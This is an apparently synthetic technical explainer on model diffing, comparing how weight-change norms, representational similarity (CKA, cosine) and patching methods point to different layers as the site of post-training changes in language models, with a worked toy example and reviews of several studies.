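# Why weight-norm, similarity and patching measures disagree about which layers carry alignment

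## What does it mean to ask where post-training changed a model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to continue a vast body of text. The resulting base model can complete a document but does not reliably follow requests. Post-training then shapes its behavior, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Developers often then apply preference optimization, which trains the model toward the better of two candidate answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The result is the tuned model, the kind people use in a chat window.

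To learn what post-training did to a model, researchers compare the model's internals before and after, a practice called model diffing. Much of this work tries to find which of the model's several dozen layers carry the new behavior. Researchers measure how far the weights moved, how similar the internal states remain, or what happens when they swap states between the two versions. These methods often give different answers for the same pair of models. Some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the measures, and some comes from the fact that "where" has several meanings, each of which can have its own correct answer.

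### Base and tuned models

The comparison is possible because the two models have the same shape. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) defines such a pair by identical architecture: every weight matrix has the same dimensions in both models, and only the numbers inside differ. Researchers can therefore subtract one model from the other, entry by entry:

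$$\Delta\theta = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Researchers can also take a part from one model and run it inside the other. Any difference in how the tuned model behaves on a given input comes from the weight change $\Delta\theta$.

Post-training changes nearly every part of a model, so listing the changed parts does little to narrow down the location. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares the weight tensors (arrays of weights) of several released pairs of base and tuned models. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 291 tensors is identical in the two models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 2 of 339 are, both small bias vectors. Most of the changes are slight, though their size varies considerably between releases. Relative to the size of the base weights, the average change per block is 0.6% in Mistral-v0.3, 4.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 11%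 to 16% in the Llama-3.2 models. A claim about location is therefore a claim about which of these many changes matter most for a given behavior.

Small changes fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches a format and style of response. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that, if so, post-training should leave the model's internal states largely intact and change how the model turns them into an answer. Testing this requires an account of what the internal states are.

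### Layers and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts out as a representation of the token alone. Each layer then updates it in two steps, first with an attention block and then with an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the update for layer $l$ as

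$$z'_l = z_{l-1} + \text{Attn}_l(\text{Norm}(z_{l-1}))$$
$$z_l = z'_l + \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(z'_l))$$

The plus signs mean that each block reads the vector and adds to it rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier blocks have added, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

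Normalization (Norm) rescales the copy of the vector that a block reads to a standard size, without rescaling the stream itself. Attention moves information between positions through several heads, each of which selects earlier positions and copies some of their content to the current one. The MLP works on each position separately. Its neurons respond to patterns in the incoming vector, and each adds its own fixed vector in proportion to its response. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

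Token position matters as much as layer, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If a prompt contains a text followed by a question about it, the states at the text positions cannot depend on the question, and information about the text can reach the answer only through later positions. A layer number alone therefore doesn't fully specify a location in the model. In Laubrock's experiments, swapping the text's states had quite different effects from swapping the question's states at the same layer.

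### Three families of measure

The simplest measure needs no input text at all. For each layer, one adds up the squared differences between tuned and base weights and takes the root:

$$\Delta W^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in \text{layer } l} \lVert W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F^2}$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Applied to the difference in weights, it gives the raw weight-difference norm, and dividing that by the norm of the base weights gives the relative version. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the raw norm to the attention matrices of each layer.

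Similarity measures compare activations, the internal states that a model computes on actual input. Both models process the same texts, the probe set, and the researcher compares their states $h$ after each layer. A basic choice is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(h_{\text{base}}, h_{\text{tuned}}) = \frac{h_{\text{base}} \cdot h_{\text{tuned}}}{\lVert h_{\text{base}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{tuned}} \rVert}$$

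A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way. The more popular index is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and compares how the inputs lie relative to one another in each model. The "alignment" in its name is unrelated to AI alignment.

Patching is an intervention. In cross-model activation patching, the researcher runs one model but replaces chosen states with those that the other model computes on the same input. Let $B$ be a score for the behavior of interest, such as the rate of refusals. When tuned states go into the base model, the recovery score is

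$$R = \frac{B_{\text{patched}} - B_{\text{base}}}{B_{\text{tuned}} - B_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a value of 1 means it closed the whole gap between the models. Weight patching works the same way, except that it copies weights into the receiving model, which then computes its own states with them.

### Four questions in one

"Where does alignment live?" can stand for any of the following:

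- Where did post-training alter the weights?
- Where do the internal states of the two models differ?
- Where does swapping states move the behavior from one model's to the other's?
- Where does further training work best?

A small invented model shows how much the answers can differ. It has ten layers, and its prompt is "Reply in French" followed by a question. The base model begins its answer with "Hello", and the tuned model begins with "Bonjour". Post-training changed only the MLP in layer 2, which now adds one unit of a "French" signal at the position of the word "French". Everything else is unchanged from pretraining. A head in layer 5 copies any such signal to the last position, where the answer forms, and the MLP in layer 9 converts one unit of signal there into ten units of push toward "Bonjour". In the base model, this head and this MLP receive no "French" signal.

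Subtracting the weights gives zero everywhere except in layer 2. The states tell another story. At the last position they are identical through layer 4, differ by one unit from layer 5 to layer 8, and differ by about ten units from layer 9 on, so the largest difference appears at layer 9. Now copy the tuned model's last-position state into the base model. After any of the first four layers this changes nothing, and from layer 5 onward it produces "Bonjour". (At the position of "French", the same swap works only after layers 2, 3 and 4, because by the end of layer 5 the head has already read that position.)

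For the question about training, suppose the developers want the model to answer in French only when the user's question is about food, and will train one MLP to add this exception. A head in layer 7 copies the question's topic to the last position, and a head in layer 8 removes it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some real heads remove information this way. The MLP in layer 2 cannot learn the exception because the model has not yet read the user's question at the position of "French", and by layer 9 the topic is gone. Only the MLP in layer 7 receives both the signal and the topic. The four questions therefore have different answers, layers 2, 9, 5 and 7, and the differences are not due to measurement error.

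The example simplifies a finding by Sun and colleagues, who studied Llama-3.2-3B on requests to answer in capital letters. Transplanting weights pointed mostly to neurons in shallow layers, which supply the control signal. Patching activations pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, which gather the signal and pass it on. Neurons in later layers then turned it into output. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, appears to have similar stages. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) places the representations in early layers, the causal computation in later ones, and the commitment to an output later still.

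Earlier work on stored facts had already found a gap between locating something in a model and changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and located each one with causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise and then restores clean states at one place at a time to see where the right answer returns. Then they overwrote the facts at various layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. They did not reject tracing, which shows where the model carries a fact during a run, but this turned out to be different from where an edit succeeds.

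Post-training shows a similar split between the layers whose weights change most and the layers that are most useful to train. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-13B, an open model, the weight change roughly doubled from the early layers to the last. Yet training only the middle three fifths of the layers gave the best results on grade-school mathematics problems, with 30% accuracy, against 27% for training all layers and 22% for training only the first fifth. In the 1B model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, against 19% for all layers. Some of these margins are small.

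### What depends on the answer

Developers often update only part of a model, commonly with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to chosen layers and leaves the original weights fixed. Published methods choose these layers differently. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output, aiming to preserve the model's other capabilities. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how harmless and harmful prompts separate from layer to layer, then trains the block where the separation grows most, about a third of the network. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) sets the boundaries of candidate windows of layers partly by patching, then trains each window and keeps the best. Comparing the trained windows is a sensible precaution, because a measure used alone would determine which layers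 are trained even though it may not show which are best to train.

Developers face the same problem when they try to protect a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on new data can weaken refusals, so some defenses identify safety-critical layers and shield them during training. *SLDR* (2026) instead repairs a few layers afterward, selecting them by strengthening layers and observing whether refusals rise or fall. In the ten-layer example, a developer who froze layer 9 because the states differ most there would leave layer 2, the only layer that carries the new behavior, open to overwriting.

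Monitoring often relies on probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal states. A probe trained on the base model remains useful after post-training only if the tuned model still represents the property in the same way at the same place. This largely holds for the truth of simple statements. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to the tuned model. It classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the tuned model. Laubrock found that transfer depends on the token position. In six model families, probes that distinguish human-written from AI-written text transferred with little loss at the positions of the text, although many scored too close to the maximum there for a loss to show. At the last token position, they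 lost much of their sensitivity in the upper third of the network.

### Several behaviors under one name

In this literature, "alignment" covers following instructions, refusing harmful requests, answering in a preferred style, and more. These behaviors may not share a location, and post-training may not change them in the same way. Du and colleagues found that post-training barely changes the direction in the residual stream that encodes truth, but does change the direction that governs refusal. Removing the tuned model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction from the tuned model left them at 95%. Post-training can also affect parts of a single behavior differently. For sycophancy, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that post-training barely changes the heads that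 retrieve an answer, but more than doubles the average effect of the strongest heads that carry a user's stated opinion.

The location of the change also depends on the behavior. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) traces transferable refusal mainly to MLP weights in the middle of the network, whereas the neurons that Sun and colleagues found for instruction following lie in shallow layers. The two works use different methods and models, so this contrast is only suggestive. Sun and colleagues provide firmer evidence by comparing six formatting instructions, including avoiding commas, adding a title and writing in capitals. The most important heads and neurons overlapped little across the six. When the researchers transplanted the neurons for one instruction into the base model, the largest gain was usually on that same instruction. A localization claim therefore has to specify the behavior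 as well as the layer, and "instruction following" may be too broad a category.

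## Which layers does each measure point to in the same models?

Applying several measures to the same models gives a cleaner comparison than setting Sun and colleagues against *Localizing Safety Alignment*. Zhao and colleagues did this with five pairs of base and tuned models, four from the OLMo 2 family and one from Mistral. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models and compared the layers that had changed with the layers the new task depends on. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) trained more than a thousand models to learn which layers' weight changes accompany better performance. In all three studies, at least one measure of change peaks near the output, while the layers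 that matter by some other standard are mostly elsewhere.

### Late layers change most, middle layers train best

Zhao and colleagues chose OLMo 2 and Mistral because they wanted models tuned with SFT alone, without preference optimization or reinforcement learning. They ran both models in each pair on inputs from seven benchmarks, averaged the states over the tokens of each input, and computed CKA at each layer. In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers, CKA stays above 0.98 until about layer 56 and then falls to about 0.94 at the end. Cosine similarity also drops late. The distance between the two models' average states stays below 1 through most of the network, then jumps to over 12 within the last five layers. A CKA of 0.94 is still high, so the two models arrange the inputs in much the same way even at the layer where they differ most.

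The logit lens, a technique that feeds an intermediate layer's state straight into the model's output matrix, also points to late layers. Through the first 50 layers of OLMo2-32B, it predicts the next token correctly less than 5% of the time. Over the last 14 layers, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rises above 60%, then falls to 52% at the final layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to do the task emerges late. That conclusion may be too strong, because the output matrix was trained on last-layer states. Low accuracy at earlier layers may only mean that the information is there in a form this matrix cannot decode.

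Some distinctive features of late layers exist before post-training. Zhao and colleagues measured each model separately, for instance by how many dimensions its states effectively occupy, and found nearly identical curves for the base and tuned models. In OLMo2-13B, this number falls in the last fifth of the network to less than a fifth of its value in the middle, both before and after tuning.

The weight change in OLMo2-13B also rises mostly after the midpoint, from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it travels back through the network. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that state changes grew toward the output in 189 of 190 standard runs. It tests this kind of explanation by equalizing the relative weight change across layers.

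But the best layers to train were lower down, in OLMo2-13B as well as in the 7B and 32B models. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five equal segments and applied LoRA to only some of them, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly equal. In OLMo2-7B, training only the second segment from the input gave 37.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 28% for LoRA in all layers. In OLMo2-32B, training the second and third segments together gave 32%, compared with 29% for all layers and 25% for the first segment alone.

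They also divided OLMo2-13B into ten segments and tested it on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic and harmless statements. Accuracy rose from 45.0% when they trained the first segment to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to its lowest, 38.2%, for the tenth, where weights and states had changed most. Training the early layers gave much better results than training the last segment, and the first segment did as well as the seventh. These scores need some caution because all ten are below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing if the test is a two-way choice between toxic and harmless.

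Training the middle layers also disturbed the model least. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a rise after training suggests that the model has lost some of what it knew. On prompts from IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, the untuned OLMo2-13B had a perplexity of 14.53. Training the third and fourth segments raised it to 14.54, training the last segment to 14.65, and training all layers to 14.70. The differences are small, but training the two middle segments raised perplexity less than training the last one, even though they contain twice as many layers.

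### Gaps between the measurements

The similarity curves compare released models, but the weight curve comes from separate runs in which Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on another dataset, so the profiles don't all describe the same training. Subtracting the released models' weights from each other would have required no training and would have shown where the developers' own SFT changed the model. Without that comparison, a late rise in both curves could reflect a general tendency of fine-tuning, or two different changes that happen to have similar profiles.

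The weight curve also omits the MLP, since it covers only the attention matrices. The MLP usually holds most of a layer's weights, and Sun and colleagues and *Localizing Safety Alignment* found much of what they were looking for there. If a layer's attention matrices barely changed, the curve would show little change even though its MLP could have changed heavily.

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of −0.79 between weight change and cosine similarity across the layers of OLMo2-13B. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that mostly rise or fall with depth will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other, and neighboring layers are far from independent data points. The correlation confirms that both measures show more change toward the output, which was already visible from the curves.

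In the study's most direct causal test, Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in the base model with the tuned versions, and vice versa, then measured performance. With the base version of OLMo2-13B's output head, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. Harada and colleagues count 14,042 questions in the full test, so these effects would amount to about 14, 28 and 42 questions. For a model that answers 60% correctly, the sampling error is about 0.004, larger than any of the three effects. Comparing which answers flipped could detect smaller effects, since both versions answer the same questions.

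Zhao and colleagues concede that the gain is small and rely more on the pattern, which recurs across datasets and models. But MMLU is poorly suited to this comparison because it tests knowledge that a base model mostly has already, which leaves little behavior for a swap to transfer. A benchmark that the base model fails and the tuned model passes would give the recovery score a large enough denominator.

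The training results are more reliable, at least in one model. On GSM8K's full test of 1,319 questions, the gap of 9.5 points in OLMo2-7B is about five times its sampling error. The paper's abstract puts the largest gain at 10.2%. The gaps of 3 points in the 13B and 32B models are less than twice their sampling error, even before accounting for variation between training runs. The winning segments are the second in the 7B model, the second and third in the 32B, and the second to fourth in the 13B. Picking the best of several configurations by its test score tends to overstate its advantage. Zhao and colleagues call the winning segment in the 7B model "upper-middle", but their own numbering places it between 20% and 40% of the way from input to output.

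Even a perfectly reliable result here would show only where a new update restricted to certain layers helps most. OLMo 2's original training had no such restriction and may have made its useful changes in different layers. For example, training only the last layers might fail because they cannot reach the computation that needs to change, but the late-layer changes in a fully trained model might still be essential in combination with earlier ones.

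### How edge attribution patching scores a model's parts

Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching to learn which layers a task depends on after fine-tuning. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced this fast method for finding the parts of a model that carry out a task.

An edge is a connection between two components, such as a head and a later MLP. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to the MLP contains one term from each earlier component, and the edge is the term from the head. To test the edge by ordinary activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt but replaces that term with its value on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the key information. The edge's importance is the effect on a score $L$, often the output score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Both prompts go through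 the same model, unlike in cross-model patching.

Each edge needs its own run, and Syed and colleagues found this too expensive even for GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. Their shortcut estimates the effect from the slope of $L$ at the clean run:

$$L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{clean}} \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

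Here $e$ is the value of the edge. The first factor is how much the corruption changes $e$, and the second is how sensitive the score is to $e$. Two forward passes give the first factor for all edges at once, and one backward pass gives the second. The researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps the top $k$.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one, which is often false. On a task in which a small model completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching and found only a weak relation ($R^2 = 0.27$). The estimates were also too large by about a factor of two. The method fails where the slope is zero, as it is when $L$ measures the distance from the model's own unpatched output. Even so, its rankings recovered known circuits better on average than a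 slower method based on real patching. Syed and colleagues recommend using it as a first filter, followed by real patching.

### What a task uses and what fine-tuning changed

Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. CKA between the base and tuned versions falls most in roughly the last 10% of layers, in every model and on every dataset. This matches the late drop in OLMo 2, although Li and colleagues compared the states of individual tokens, while Zhao and colleagues averaged over each input.

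They also measured how far attention had shifted between the base and tuned models. At each position, a head distributes its attention over the available positions, and they compared the two models' distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The depth profile of the layer-averaged divergence varies with both task and model. Its size also varies, from about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B to between 0 and 1 in Llama-2-7B. Even two measures of internal change, neither of them causal, can therefore have quite different depth profiles.

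For edge attribution patching, Li and colleagues corrupted the inputs by masking the text each task depends on. They masked "tedious" in the review fragment "a sometimes tedious film", for example, the answer in the passage for question answering, and the whole English sentence for translation. They kept the 400 highest-ranked edges, which alone preserved at least 90% of performance, and summed their scores by layer. Many layers contributed almost nothing. The layers with the largest attention shifts often didn't have the highest scores, and Li and colleagues describe the size of internal change as only weakly correlated with causal relevance.

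Entropy measures how evenly each profile is spread across layers, scaled from 0 (everything in one layer) to 1 (an even spread). The attribution profiles have entropies from 0.40 to 0.74, and the attention changes are more evenly spread. Part of this difference comes from the calculation, because keeping only the top 400 edges tends to concentrate the attribution profiles, while the attention profiles average over every head. Assigning an edge to a layer also requires a convention, since the two components it joins may be in distant layers.

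Because the scores are approximations, Li and colleagues checked them with real patching. Corrupting the top 400 edges cut performance by 79% to 86%, depending on model and task, while corrupting 400 random edges cut it by 44% to 67%. The ranking clearly contains information, since the top edges reduced performance by 13 to 38 percentage points more than random ones. But it is less selective than the 79% to 86% drops alone suggest, because corrupting random edges also removed about half of the models' performance.

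The larger limitation is that the scores describe only the tuned model. In the previous section's ten-layer example, post-training changed only layer 2, which supplies the "French" signal that layer 5 copies and layer 9 amplifies tenfold. Suppose a researcher masks the word "French" and scores the edges of the tuned model. The edge from layer 2 to layer 5 carries one unit, and each unit adds ten units of push toward "Bonjour", so the edge scores 10. The edges from layer 5 to layer 9 and from layer 9 to the output also score 10. All three layers look equally important, even though post-training didn't change layers 5 and 9.

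Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that an explanation of the tuned model alone cannot establish whether a feature arose during fine-tuning or was there before. They also note that CKA can locate a divergence between two models without showing that it affects the behavior. The mismatch that Li and colleagues found is therefore between where the states changed, whether or not the change affects the task, and what the task uses, whether or not it came from fine-tuning. The same patching calculation could address the change itself if the base model's activations replaced the corrupted ones.

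One experiment by Li and colleagues does connect the scores to training. Fine-tuning on one task often hurt performance on a second task, and the damage was greater when the two tasks shared more high-scoring components. When they froze the shared components during fine-tuning, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better, in relative terms, than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they tried. Ordinary fine-tuning had evidently altered components that the second task needed, though those components aren't necessarily in the layers that changed most.

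None of the six datasets concerns alignment, and the largest model has 7 billion parameters. Classifying reviews or translating software messages may depend on different components than refusing a request or following an instruction. The nearest comparison for preference training is *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which patched activations between versions of Llama-3.2-1B with and without that training. In that one pair, it found the effect in a narrow band of middle layers.

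### Weight changes that go with better performance

Harada and colleagues trained enough models for statistical analysis. They fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese, on ten English datasets of general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. Of 1,070 training runs, 1,059 succeeded, and they have released the tuned models. The main results cover ten of the base models, scored on 12 benchmarks.

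The size of the weight change grows toward the output. Its correlation with the model's overall gain in accuracy, calculated separately at each depth, is positive and strongest about 60% of the way through the network, and weaker toward both ends. At that depth, the correlation also appears within individual base models, so it does not come merely from some base models changing and improving more than others.

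This correlation runs across models, whereas Zhao and colleagues correlated two curves across the layers of one model. The weak correlation in late layers means that the amount of late change is less useful for distinguishing successful runs from poor ones. The late changes could still be necessary. If the last layer changed by about the same large amount in every run, good or bad, that amount could not predict which runs succeed, even if all of them needed the change.

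The peak also doesn't prove that changes in the middle layers cause the gains. Harada and colleagues found that fine-tuning works better on data that the base model already predicts well. Such data might improve the model and also happen to change its middle layers more. The general instruction sets Alpaca and UltraChat improved results on most benchmarks, while FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, worsened them on most. Testing for causation would require controlling which layers change, as Zhao and colleagues did with LoRA.

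The two studies support each other only loosely. The second fifth of the layers did best in OLMo2-7B, which in a 32-layer model means roughly layers 7 to 13, while the correlation reported by Harada and colleagues peaks near layer 19. Both count as the middle of the network, but a developer who could train only six layers would choose different ones depending on which study they followed. The wider bands that did best in the 13B and 32B models do extend to 60% of the network's depth, about where the correlation peaks.

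Harada and colleagues also measured the intrinsic dimension of the states, an estimate of how many independent directions are needed to describe the spread of a set of vectors. They computed it for the last token of nearly 10,000 training prompts. In the lower half of the network, the base and tuned models barely differ. From about 60% of the depth through to the output, the tuned models have a higher intrinsic dimension. Of the ten base models, only Yi1.5-9B shows no such increase. The difference in states begins around the depth where weight change best predicts accuracy, and well before the sharp late drop in CKA. Whether a researcher would name the middle or the end of the network depends on whether they looked for the first sizable difference or the largest one.

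The accuracy gains combine many abilities. Ten of the 12 benchmarks test mathematics, code, knowledge or exam questions, and two, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, test instruction following. None tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The peak at 60% therefore reflects general improvement after SFT, and the most influential depth for a single behavior could be different.

### The measures side by side

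The table lists what each measure singled out and what it estimates.

| Study | Measure | Layers named | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | CKA between released models | Last eighth of OLMo2-32B | Difference in how the two models arrange inputs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Raw weight-difference norm, attention only, separate runs | Final layers of OLMo2-13B | Distance the attention weights moved in a new fine-tuning run |
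| Zhao and colleagues | Swapping blocks of weights | Middle layers of OLMo2-13B, by at most 0.003 on MMLU | Effect of exchanged layers on benchmark accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues | LoRA confined to segments | Second fifth (7B), second and third (32B), second to fourth (13B) | Accuracy attainable by training only those layers |
| Li and colleagues | CKA before and after fine-tuning | Last tenth | Difference in how the two models arrange inputs |
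| Li and colleagues | Divergence of attention patterns | Varies with model and task | Shift in where heads attend |
| Li and colleagues | Edge attribution patching | A few layers, often not those whose attention changed most | Approximate contribution to a task within the tuned model |
| Harada and colleagues | Size of weight change | Upper layers | Distance the weights moved |
| Harada and colleagues | Correlation of weight change with accuracy gain | About 60% of depth | How well the amount of change at a depth predicts improvement across models |
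| Harada and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension of states | From about 60% of depth to the output | Change in the number of directions the states occupy |

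## What does the size of a weight change measure, and how do parameter scale and matrix width distort it?

Subtracting the weights identified the right layer in the ten-layer example because the difference was exactly zero in every other layer. In real models nearly every tensor changes, so researchers have to judge which changes are large. That depends on the norm they choose, the shape of each matrix, and details of training that may have little to do with what the model learned.

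### Four norms

Take one weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and let $\Delta W$ be its tuned version minus its base version. Its size has at least four definitions:

| Norm | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F$ | Total distance the entries moved |
| Relative | $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F$ | That distance as a share of the base matrix's size |
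| Per-parameter | $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \sqrt{mn}$ | Typical movement of a single entry |
| Spectral | $\max_x \lVert \Delta W x \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$ | Largest factor by which the change can stretch an input |

A whole layer's relative norm divides the layer's raw norm by the same quantity for its base weights.

Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020) applied a version of the relative norm to image-recognition networks in *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*. They tracked it from one pass over the data to the next, using absolute values instead of squares. They proposed it as a proxy for how much each layer is learning, on the assumption that a layer whose weights have stopped moving is close to its optimum. Later layers generally changed more, but in one network, VGG-19, they changed least on the two easiest datasets. The assumption is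 about when a layer stops learning, not what the learned change does.

Any weight change $\Delta W$ is a sum of independent parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so it measures only the strongest part. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, so it includes every part. A rank-one change has only one part, so its two norms are equal.

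### The same small change in matrices of different shapes

Llama-3.1-8B has a residual stream with 4,096 entries, an MLP with 14,336 neurons, and keys and values with 1,024 entries each (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*). Suppose that post-training moves every weight by 0.0001, up or down at random. For an $m \times n$ matrix, the raw norm of the change is then $0.0001\sqrt{mn}$, and its spectral norm is about $0.0001(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})$, by a standard result for large random matrices.

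| Matrix | Shape | Raw norm | Spectral norm | Per-parameter norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key or value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Query or attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |
| Each of three MLP matrices | 4,096 × 14,336 | 0.77 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |

An MLP matrix changed almost four times as much as the key matrix by the raw norm, although every entry in both matrices moved equally far. Width also distorts comparisons between models. If a square matrix doubles in width and its entries move as before, the raw norm of the change doubles, but the spectral norm grows by a factor of only about 1.4.

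Matrix width determines which matrices dominate a layer's total weight change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three MLP matrices hold 81% of each layer's weights, so the total mostly reflects changes to the MLP. Each attention weight would have to change about twice as much as each MLP weight for attention to contribute equally. Width alone cannot produce a late peak in the depth profile of a model like this, because its layers all have the same shapes.

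The direction of the change matters even more than the shape of the matrix. In the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the random change has a Frobenius norm of 0.41 and a spectral norm of about 0.013. A rank-one change with the same spectral norm has a Frobenius norm of only 0.013, which is 32 times smaller. For an input of length 64, the usual length of a normalized vector with 4,096 entries, the random change shifts the output by about 0.41 whichever way the input points. The rank-one change shifts it by about 0.01 for a typical random input, but by about 0.8, twice as much as the random change, if the input lies along the one input direction it acts on.

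Real changes can be close to rank one. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to play chess using LoRA and reinforcement learning, then decomposed the weight change from reinforcement learning. On average, each matrix's change effectively used 2.5 of a possible 32 directions. The largest change, in the MLP of layer 19, had 89% of its energy (its squared Frobenius norm) in one direction. Its spectral norm is therefore about 44 times that of a random change with the same Frobenius norm.

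Kshirsagar also reports that 86.2% of the total energy lies in the MLP, and describes the change as concentrated. But the MLP holds about 81% of the weights in each layer of Qwen3-14B, so an even spread would put about 81% of the energy there. The MLP's gate matrix is better evidence of concentration, because it has 56.5% of the energy and only 27% of the weights.

### What the optimizer adds

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative. Adam keeps a running average $\hat{m}$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $\hat{v}$ of its square, and updates the weight by

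$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient became ten times larger, the numerator and denominator would grow together and the step would stay the same. Each weight thus moves by roughly $\eta$ per step if its gradient keeps the same sign, and by less if the sign keeps flipping.

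For a matrix with $N$ entries, $T$ steps therefore give a raw norm of about $\eta T\sqrt{N}$ if the gradients always agree in sign, and about $\eta\sqrt{TN}$ if their signs are random. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the per-entry movement of 0.0001 in the worked example takes 100 steps in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The norm depends on the number of parameters, the learning rate, the length of training and how consistently the gradients agree in sign, but not on the size of the gradients.

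Under Adam, a gradient that is uniformly weaker in early layers would not make their steps smaller. This complicates Zhao and colleagues' explanation that weight change rises in later layers because the training signal weakens on its way back from the output. The early gradients might still be less consistent, which would produce the same rise for a different reason.

How consistent the gradient direction is from step to step varies greatly between training methods. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers to a prompt against one another. In three Qwen2.5 models trained on competition mathematics, the cosine similarity between gradients at different steps was 0.61 to 0.85 under SFT and about zero under GRPO. With the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps, SFT should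 therefore move the weights farther, even if both methods changed behavior equally.

Weight decay, which many training runs include, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink the weights by 0.1%. Decay alone would give every layer the same relative change and a raw change proportional to its base norm. It also moves weights that receive no gradient. In LoRA, decay instead shrinks the added matrices, which pulls the model back toward the base.

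Rounding can hide a change or enlarge it. Developers often store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so an increase of 0.0001 rounds up to 0.00012. Near 0.05 the gap is about 0.00024, so the same increase rounds to zero. Matrices with large weights can therefore seem to have changed less than they did.

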